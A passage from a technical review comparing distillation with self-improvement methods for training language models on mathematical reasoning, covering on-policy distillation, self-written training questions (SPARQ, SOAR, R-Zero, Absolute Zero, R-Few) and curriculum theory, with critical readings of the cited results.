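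Tests with many attempts also favour distillation. Yue, Chen and colleagues found that a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, unlike the models they trained by reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods from the same 8B checkpoint. Further distillation raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 74.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% with about ten times the compute. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only with distillation, from 90.0% to 93.3%, but this is a difference of one problem. On AIME 2025, that share also rose only with distillation, again by one problem.

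### What small students fail to pick up

The Qwen3 comparison used on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes an answer and the teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point. The student gets corrections to its own mistakes, but the teacher never writes out a solution. If the student's attempts never come near a workable approach, these corrections are of little use.

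*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into models with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters and tested them on school arithmetic, AIME 2026 and an easier competition. When the models answered directly, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's average accuracy, from largest to smallest. When they reasoned at length first, after initial training on short outside solutions, the students reached only 76%, 46% and 34%. The gap between students and teacher was widest on AIME 2026, where the two smaller students had at most a tenth of the teacher's accuracy.

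At most an eighth of a student's gain came from problems it had never solved before training, although these made up 23% to 60% of the tests. The largest student was a partial exception. With long reasoning, it went from solving 12 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems at least once in 48 attempts to solving 21.

The smaller students often failed because they kept reasoning until they reached the length limit, sometimes after writing down the correct value. The teacher gave a high probability to stopping where a student had stopped, but almost none at any point in a response that reached the limit. Training therefore kept many of the stops after a correct answer and removed most of the others, which left the weakest students with very few.

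Facts also transfer poorly under this method. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) used random tables, each giving one digit for every pair of digits, as artificial facts. The students knew 20 tables and could apply them in a simple chain, where each step uses the previous result. One teacher knew five more tables. Another knew only the original 20 but could solve branching problems, where the solver has to keep a result for later use.

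Across four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, students of the second teacher solved an average of 79.1% of branching problems with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the first teacher answered only 13.1% of direct questions about the new tables, and 0.5% when they had to chain several of them. On real tests, the same training raised mathematics scores by 6.5 points but didn't improve recall of recent facts.

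Most of this difference comes from the formula for comparing the two models' probabilities. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *P*(*v*) log(*P*(*v*)/*T*(*v*)), where *P* and *T* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token *v*. This formula weights each token by the student's probability, so a token with a very low student probability has little influence. Forward KL, Σ *T*(*v*) log(*T*(*v*)/*P*(*v*)), weights each token by the teacher's probability instead. If there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.9, forward KL pushes the student towards the right token about 100 times as hard as reverse KL does. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, they recovered much of the missing factual transfer.

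A student can outperform its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6B student trained with a variant of the paper's method beat its 8B teacher on Knights & Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying. The teacher scored 64.5%, and a student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation scored lower than that.

### Choosing a teacher and a set of questions

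A higher-scoring teacher can also make a student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) distilled a 7B model into a 1.5B model from the same family. The 1.5B student had already improved through reinforcement learning, and the 7B teacher scored slightly higher. The student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning, as it also did when the teacher was its own earlier version. The method rewards a student for matching the teacher's probabilities, and the two teachers gave nearly the same probabilities on this student's answers. Teachers that had gained new abilities through further reinforcement learning helped much more.

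Training a student model on a teacher's written solutions can fail too. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that most student-teacher pairs lowered the student's score. These students had already been instruction-tuned, so they had existing skills that further training could weaken.

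No simple rule identifies the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that students taught by QwQ-32B outscored those taught by DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points with programming data and 2.6 with mathematics data, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored much higher than QwQ-32B on several of the tests. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), however, reports that with questions from the same OpenThoughts collection, QwQ-32B produced the weakest students and the newest version of DeepSeek-R1 produced the strongest.

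The benefit also varies by subject. DeepSeek distilled that newer version into the base model of Qwen3-8B. According to AI Toolbox's *DeepSeek R1*, the distilled model scored 86.0% on the AIME 2024 math exam, 10 points above the standard Qwen3-8B, but 61.1% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, slightly below the standard model's 62.0%.

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice between two good teacher models. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, using 31,600 examples from each, all answered by DeepSeek-R1. The best source led to an average of 38.8% across eight tests and the worst to 21.6%. Model-written questions were not generally worse than human-written ones. One model-written collection of mathematics questions did about as well on the mathematics tests as the best human-written collection (58.8% and 58.5%).

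Adding more question sources didn't help. Drawing programming questions from the best two sources gave an average of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% from 16 sources. Checking the teacher's answers didn't clearly help either, perhaps because a strong teacher makes fewer mistakes or because its flawed solutions still contain useful reasoning.

### SPARQ: changing only the question writer

In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) did the reverse of Kim and colleagues' first experiment. They used the same model to answer the questions and changed the one that wrote them.

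The question writer starts from one of 7,500 human-written MATH problems and writes a variation of it, along with an answer. The student, a Gemma-2-9B model already fine-tuned on those MATH problems, then tries the new problem 16 times. A problem stays in the training set if between 10% and 90% of the attempts match the writer's answer, and the student trains only on its own solutions that reached that answer.

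| Question writer | Student's accuracy on MATH | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | n/a |
| Gemma 2B | about 43% | 5 |
| Gemma 9B (the student's own model) | about 45.5% | 7.5 |
| Gemma 27B | 47% | 9 |

The paper reports a 20% gain from self-written problems and a 5% gain from the 2B writer's problems, which makes the weak writer look far worse than it was. The 20% is relative to the starting score, but the 5% fits the other results only if it means percentage points. The relative gain from the 2B writer's problems was about 13%.

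A problem writer much weaker than the student thus produced more than half of the largest gain. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the student training on its own checked solutions to problems like the test problems, and a better writer added a few points. The human-written seeds may account for much of this, since they gave even the 2B model a sound problem to vary. Havrilla and colleagues did not test the method without the seeds.

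A summary can easily leave out a stronger model's contribution. The paper's abstract describes a method that uses "only a single model" and improves performance by up to 24%. That figure matches the relative gain from 38% to 47%, but the 27B model wrote the problems for that result.

SPARQ's filter limits how much the method can help with hard cases. In a typical run, only about 80,000 of 320,000 problems passed, and the student never matched the writer's answer on most of the rest. Some of these were invalid. Judging by Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions, problems the student found harder were also more likely to have a wrong answer. But among the problems that passed, training on those with an average success rate of 20% led to a score over 2.5 points higher than training on those with an average of 80%.

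### Listing and removing the outside inputs

To separate self-improvement from distillation, a developer can first list everything that enters the training loop from outside, including seed tasks, reference answers, labels, judges, programs that check answers and any stronger model. The developer can then remove each input, or replace it with the model's own output, and measure how much of the gain remains. The amount of training data should stay the same, or the comparison will also include the effect of having less data.

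The table applies this test to five systems, using experiments that their developers have already run.

| System | Outside inputs | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | Human-written MATH problems, 27B question writer | About 7.5 of 9 points survive when the student's own model writes the questions. Nobody removed the seeds. |
| Guided Self-Improvement (state reset, Llama3-8B) | Known answers, reference solutions | Without the guidance, the model does slightly worse than one simply fine-tuned on the reference solutions. |
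| Pu and colleagues' Python loop | An interpreter that filters programs and sets rewards | Accuracy falls slightly without it in the rewards, but collapses without the filter. |
| R-Zero | No questions or answers, only a prompt asking for competition mathematics | The gains of the first one to three rounds need no outside data, but later rounds lose some or all of them. |
| R-Quest | Labels and reference answers from GPT-5.6-Sol | Unknown, because no run removed them entirely. |

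R-Zero's early gains count as self-improvement by this test, and so do most of SPARQ's if we accept its human-written seeds as a starting point. Guided Self-Improvement depends on outside help, as does Pu and colleagues' loop.

Removing one input at a time can be misleading, because another input may make up for the missing one. In Pu and colleagues' invented language, for example, the interpreter's rewards mattered only when the filter was off.

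A method's name doesn't always show where its inputs come from. In on-policy self-distillation, as in Sick and colleagues' method, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information. If a person wrote that information, the method has an outside input even though it uses no stronger model. The gain may also be too small to need much explanation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 34.0% on four sets of competition problems before training and between 32.7% and 38.1% afterwards, depending on the length of the training responses.

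The list must also include the starting model's history. Qwen3-8B had learned from larger models before its release, so a loop that starts from it may only be making abilities it learned from them more reliable. Removing inputs from the loop would not reveal this. Starting from a base model, as R-Zero does, avoids the problem unless the pretraining text contains other models' output.

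## Can a model write questions that help it solve what it cannot yet solve?

A stronger model can supply correct answers to questions that the solver always fails. Without one, the solver might still make progress by practising on easier, related questions until it can occasionally solve the hard ones. If the solver can write those easier questions itself, a self-training loop could improve on hard cases without starting from a correct answer to any of them. This has worked on a small scale in experiments, with outside help such as a set of hard problems with known answers.

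### Why training stalls when every answer is wrong

GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group. If the solver samples *G* answers to a question and answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage of that answer, *A*ᵢ, is *r*ᵢ minus the group's average reward. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The question then changes the solver's parameters in proportion to

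(1/*G*) Σ *A*ᵢ ∇log π(*a*ᵢ),

where π(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that the solver gives to answer *a*ᵢ, and ∇log π(*a*ᵢ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely.

With one correct answer in eight, the average reward is 0.125. Before any division, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are right. Chen and colleagues' penalty restores an update when every answer is wrong, but it can't point the solver towards a right one.

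In *Goldilocks RL* (2026), if the solver answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* answers score the same is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight answers, that is under 1% at *p* = 0.5, 66% at *p* = 0.05 and 99% at *p* = 0.001. Most attempts at hard questions are therefore wasted, even when the solver can occasionally solve them.

One response is to choose questions of middling difficulty. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's learnability as the variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solver's success rate. For a small update, the expected gain in reward is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. Under some assumptions about how the terms of the gradient are correlated, the paper proves that this squared length is at most *K* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *K* measures how strongly the solver's word choices respond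 to changes in its parameters. The solver therefore can't learn much from one update on a question with *p* near zero, but it may also learn nothing from a question with *p* = 0.5. The NeurIPS abstract overstates this result by calling it proof that the method maximises expected improvement. The bound also doesn't apply to the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation.

In LILO, the model tries each question in a large pool eight times and trains on the quarter with the highest estimated learnability. In five combinations of algorithm and dataset, models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters finished 1.6 to 2.7 points higher than with ordinary training. They also reached ordinary training's best accuracy in one third to two thirds as many steps, though the extra attempts make each step slower. With one algorithm, PPO, the time per step rose from 220 to 280 seconds.

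LILO uses the solver's time well, but it selects from existing questions and skips those the solver always fails. It can help with those only if practice on other questions happens to raise the solver's success rate on them.

### Adding easier problems

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested whether easier problems could help a model solve those it cannot yet solve. They used a puzzle about a star-shaped graph, with several branches leading out from a central node. The solver receives a list of connections and must name the nodes on the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each.

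Four reinforcement learning methods all left the solver's success rate at zero, including three that the researchers chose because they seemed suited to rare rewards. Two of those three give credit to individual steps of reasoning. They estimate a step's value by having a model finish the problem many times from just before and just after the step, then comparing the success rates. If no attempt succeeds from either point, the step gets no credit. When the researchers had more capable models finish the problems, about half the steps received non-zero credit, but the solver's responses degenerated into repeated characters. The third method, which encourages varied answers, also failed.

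The solver did learn when half of its training graphs had five branches of five nodes. It reached about 85% accuracy on the ten-by-ten graphs with an otherwise ordinary algorithm. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs reached about 65%, so most of the ability transferred without any training on the ten-by-ten graphs.

The easier graphs must require the same skills as the hard ones. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in graphs with only two branches, the solver learned to explore two branches and then answer. When they mixed in graphs with branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list and showed no sign of backtracking. Neither mixture helped with the hard graphs. Mixing all three easier kinds with the hard graphs worked, so a developer who has problems at many levels of difficulty may not need to know in advance which are useful.

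This result comes from one small model on an artificial task. People chose the easier graphs, and a program supplied the answers. In most subjects, nobody can make a problem easier by changing two numbers, so the model writing the questions would have to find useful ones on its own.

### SOAR: rewarding questions for the progress they bring

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write questions that help it solve problems it cannot yet solve. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a question writer called the teacher and a solver called the student.

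They first collected problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. This gave 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP (a collection of American competition problems) and 316 from OlympiadBench. Half of each set was for training and half for testing. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The writer produces several sets of 64 question-answer pairs. Its prompt names some subjects and a format but contains no example problems, because the writer tended to copy examples in early trials. Nothing checks whether its answers are correct.
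2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on the 64 pairs for 10 steps of reinforcement learning.
3. Each trained solver attempts 64 of the real hard problems. The reward for the set is the solver's accuracy after training minus its accuracy before, averaged over the four copies.
4. The writer trains on these rewards, and the solver returns to its earlier state.

If the average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point, which is less than one extra problem solved in 64, a solver trained on the best set is promoted to be the new starting point. The writer then has to find questions that help this better solver. In one run, the writer's rewards fell after the first promotion, and the second came about 60 steps later. No run had more than four promotions, so the sets that led to promotions in any one run contain at most 256 questions in total.

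R-Zero rewards the question-writing model when the solver's answers to a question disagree, whether or not practising on that question helps the solver. SOAR directly measures how much the questions help, which requires training the solver again for every set of questions.

Sundaram and colleagues tested the questions by training a fresh solver on the sets that had led to promotions and on the hard training problems. They then compared its pass@*k* on the hard test problems with that of several alternatives.

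| Solver's training data | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 | HARP pass@1 | HARP pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems only, four times the samples | 1.4% | 12.4% | Not run | Not run |
| Hard problems and questions from a writer rewarded for difficulty | 1.0% | 14.1% | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| SOAR's questions only | 1.0% | 18.1% | 0.6% | 11.8% |
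| Hard problems and SOAR's questions | 1.7% | 18.9% | 0.7% | 12.3% |
| Hard problems and 128 human-written MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 0.6% | 11.9% |
| Hard problems and all 6,750 MATH training problems | 2.7% | 22.0% | 1.7% | 16.2% |

The paper describes the MATH result as four times the pass@1 and twice the pass@32 of training on hard problems alone, though the rounded figures in its table put the pass@1 multiple at about 3.4. Of the 360 test problems, the solver went from solving about 2 per attempt to about 6, and from solving about 35 at least once in 32 attempts to about 68, so it still failed most of them. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation in pass@32 on MATH of 5.3 points for SOAR and 2.6 for training on hard problems alone.

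Nearly all of the pass@32 gain came from the self-written questions. A solver trained only on these questions reached 18.1% on MATH. The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the question-writing model. Questions developed on HARP raised pass@32 on OlympiadBench to 12.0%, from 6.9% with OlympiadBench's own hard problems alone.

These problems were very hard for the model but not impossible. The untrained model solved 7.5% of the MATH problems in 32 new attempts at each, after failing all 128 earlier attempts. Its score was still nearly doubling with each doubling of attempts, so it might have reached SOAR's 18.9% with around a hundred, but Sundaram and colleagues stopped at 32. Their results show that a solver can make rarely solved problems much easier by training on its own questions, but can't establish that it solved any problems the original model would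 never have solved.

SOAR also requires a lot of computing. One run takes 32 high-end Nvidia chips for 48 to 60 hours, or at least 1,500 chip-hours, while an ordinary training run on the hard problems takes about 96 chip-hours. The control with four times the samples therefore used far less computing than SOAR. A developer who already has 128 suitable human-written problems can skip the method, since those problems worked better than SOAR on MATH and about as well on HARP.

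SOAR needs hard problems with known answers. The writer never sees these problems, but its rewards depend on checking the solver's attempts against the answers. The method therefore suits a developer who has such problems but lacks easier ones that lead up to them. It can't help with a problem whose answer nobody knows unless similar problems with known answers are available. It also won't correct a solver's weakness on a topic missing from the hard set, because questions on that topic would earn no reward.

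### What made the questions useful

To test the effect of measuring progress, Sundaram and colleagues trained three other writers with a reward for difficulty. The reward for each question was 1 minus the solver's success rate, judged against the writer's own answer, or zero if the solver never matched that answer. One writer's questions barely helped on any of the three hard sets. The other two writers' questions helped more, but their results varied more than SOAR's.

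Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged samples of about 380 questions from each source. The researchers also measured variety in sets of 128 questions with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains.

| Source of questions | Well posed | Correct answer | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Writer rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
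| Writer trained with SOAR | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| Sets that earned promotions in SOAR | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

Two thirds of the answers in SOAR's most useful sets were wrong or belonged to questions that had no proper answer. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure and whether it is well posed matter more than whether its answer is correct. The table partly supports this, since correct answers weren't necessary and the writer with the most correct answers did worse than SOAR. But that writer's questions were about as well posed as the ones that earned promotions, so its lack of variety more likely explains the worse result. The researchers didn't vary correctness on its own, so the same questions might have worked better with corrected answers.

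The zero-gradient argument may explain why wrong answers did so little harm. If the writer's answer is wrong and the solver never gives it, all the solver's attempts get about the same reward, so the question has almost no effect. A wrong answer misleads the solver only if the solver sometimes produces it, which is always true of a wrong majority-vote label.

The question-writing model could already produce helpful questions before training, and some solvers trained on them did as well as SOAR's. Training made it produce helpful questions more reliably, which is a form of sharpening applied to questions instead of answers, but didn't make it better at solving the hard problems itself. Writing a useful exercise and solving the harder problem it helps with are evidently separate abilities, as they were for the models that Balepur and colleagues tested.

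New questions may help most when they are based on problems the model already solves at least half the time. *Question Begets Question* (2026) describes a loop that writes new competition problems from existing ones. It worked when the model had solved the starting problems in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. With problems solved in only 1 to 7 attempts, accuracy rose faster at first, reaching 14.17% halfway through training, but then fell back to where it had started. With a mixture of the two, accuracy plateaued early and rose no further. LILO's measure of learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of correct answers, is about equal for the two groups. For example, it is the same at 4 and 12 correct answers out of 16. But the solver trains on the new questions, not the originals, and a variation on a problem the model usually fails can easily be too hard for it to solve at all.

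### When a hard problem breaks into shorter ones

SOAR finds useful questions by trial and error. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify a class of problems for which easier questions provably help, because each long problem consists of shorter ones of the same kind.

The problems studied are step-by-step computations called semiautomata. At step *t*, a fixed rule combines the current state with the next input to produce a new state, *s*ₜ = π\*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *w*ₜ), and the solver has to predict the state after *T* steps. One example is adding a long list of numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The state is the running remainder, and any stretch of the list is a complete problem of the same kind, starting from the remainder left by the previous stretch.

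Suppose the solver can get through a block of 10 steps half the time. A 100-step problem has ten blocks, so the solver gets through all of them about once in 1,024 attempts. A 1,000-step problem would take about 10^30 attempts. But if a verifier can check the state at the end of each block, the solver can retry the first block until it is right, which takes about two attempts on average, and then start the second from there. The 100-step problem then takes about 20 attempts at single blocks.

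This produces correct states at the block boundaries, and the solver can then train on the blocks as separate short problems. It has to become very accurate on them, because errors add up. At 95% accuracy per block, it would get only 60% of ten-block problems right. The algorithm therefore uses boosting, in which each new model trains mainly on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and the models then vote on the answer. If the error on each of *L* blocks is at most 1/(4*L*), the error on the whole chain is at most 1/4. More boosting at full length reduces it to any target ε.

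Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of calls to the verifier is at most

*d*/ε + (*T*/*B*) *d* *C*ₐₙₛ + *d* *C*ₛₑq.

Here *B* is the block length and *d* measures the complexity of the possible rules. The starting model ends any block in the right state with probability at least 1/*C*ₐₙₛ, and gets every state within the block right with probability at least 1/*C*ₛₑq. The training required grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while direct training on full-length problems can require exponentially more as that number rises. Rajaraman and colleagues call this coverage expansion, because the solver gains a real chance of solving problems it had almost no chance of solving at first.

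They prove a similar result for supervised training, where they count the correct intermediate states shown to the learner. A learner that chooses which states to see can learn from a number of them that grows more slowly than any power of *T*, whereas training on complete reasoning needs a number proportional to *T*.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The same deterministic rule must compute the next state at every step, using only the current state and input. The starting model must have a reasonable chance of success on every possible short block, not just typical ones. The verifier must also work on sub-problems and never be wrong. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), the first part of the same work, leaves the extension to unreliable verifiers as an open problem, so the theory doesn't cover majority votes.

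Modular arithmetic, linear recurrences and checking whether a string matches a pattern all fit these conditions. A competition geometry problem generally doesn't, because nobody has marked where to divide it, a later step may depend on anything that came before, and the final answer can't be used to check a partial argument. The theory's curriculum also consists of pieces of problems the learner already has. The theory explains how practice on short problems can make long ones solvable, but not how a model could invent a useful exercise when it can't see the pieces.

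### Other sources of outside correction

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use information theory to argue that self-training needs outside information to keep going. They add that computation can still produce something worth learning, because some tasks are much easier in one direction than the other. For example, a program can quickly multiply two large primes to create a factoring question whose answer is already known, even though the solver may be unable to find it.

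Absolute Zero uses code in this way. The model writes programs and a Python interpreter supplies the true results, so the model's consistent errors can't become labels. The writer's reward is 1 − *p̂*, where *p̂* is the solver's measured success rate, or zero if the solver always fails. A question solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, compared with 0.25 under R-Zero's reward, so Absolute Zero pushes the writer much closer to the limit of what the solver can do, though not beyond it. Running a program also doesn't show whether it is worth practising on, and the interpreter can't help with subjects that code can't check. Liu, Qi and colleagues found that how much a model could learn from self-written coding tasks varied widely from round to round.

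SPICE takes its questions and answers from documents. The question writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers are correct, and the solver gets a reward for matching the answer in the text. Documents can therefore correct the model's factual errors and introduce topics it would rarely choose. But the writer can still misread a passage or return to the same kinds of passage, as in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, and any mistake in the document becomes a training target.

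In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe R-Few, which adds human examples to R-Zero's loop. They drew 1% or 5% of the examples in WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web, giving about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The writer's prompt includes up to five of these at a time, and the solver also trains on them directly. The team compared average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

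| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

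Small differences here mean little, because Yu, Liang and colleagues took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the SPICE paper and ran R-Zero themselves. The comparison also doesn't show how much the self-written questions added, because it includes no model trained only on the 2,300 or 11,600 human examples.

The human examples mainly improve what the writer asks about. R-Zero's questions lost much of their variety within 50 steps and then grew very long, while R-Few's stayed stable in variety and length. Examples from one subject tended to help most on that subject, so a developer could use them to fill a known gap. But R-Few, like R-Zero, still takes the answers to its self-written questions from a majority vote, so it can't correct a mistake that the solver makes nearly every time.

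None of these averages shows whether a method helped with problems the solver had never solved. EasyRL comes closer to testing this, although people wrote all its questions. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 mathematics problems with answers, rated 3.0 to 4.5 on a ten-point difficulty scale, and 18,000 without answers, rated 5.0 to 10.0. The solver first trains on the easy problems. It then attempts each harder one twice and accepts the answer if both attempts agree. If they disagree, it reconsiders and keeps only answers it can settle with enough confidence. It trains on these pseudo-labels and then returns to the remaining problems, for three rounds in all.

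EasyRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics tests from 38.5% to 50.6%. Training on the easy problems alone raised it to 43.3%, and training on all 20,000 problems with their correct answers raised it to 49.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 40.3% with EasyRL and 39.5% with full labels. On these tests, EasyRL, which used a small set of reliable easy answers, did about as well as training with a label for every problem. The gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was smaller, from 21.4% to 24.9%.

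The pseudo-labels also became more accurate in the hardest band, problems rated 9.0 to 10.0, where a version without the repeated rounds did badly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured this on training problems that the method had selected, not on new problems, and they show the improvement in a chart without stating its size. Two matching answers are also a weak check. If the solver gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time, two attempts will both give it 36% of the time, and the easy labelled problems don't help detect the mistake.
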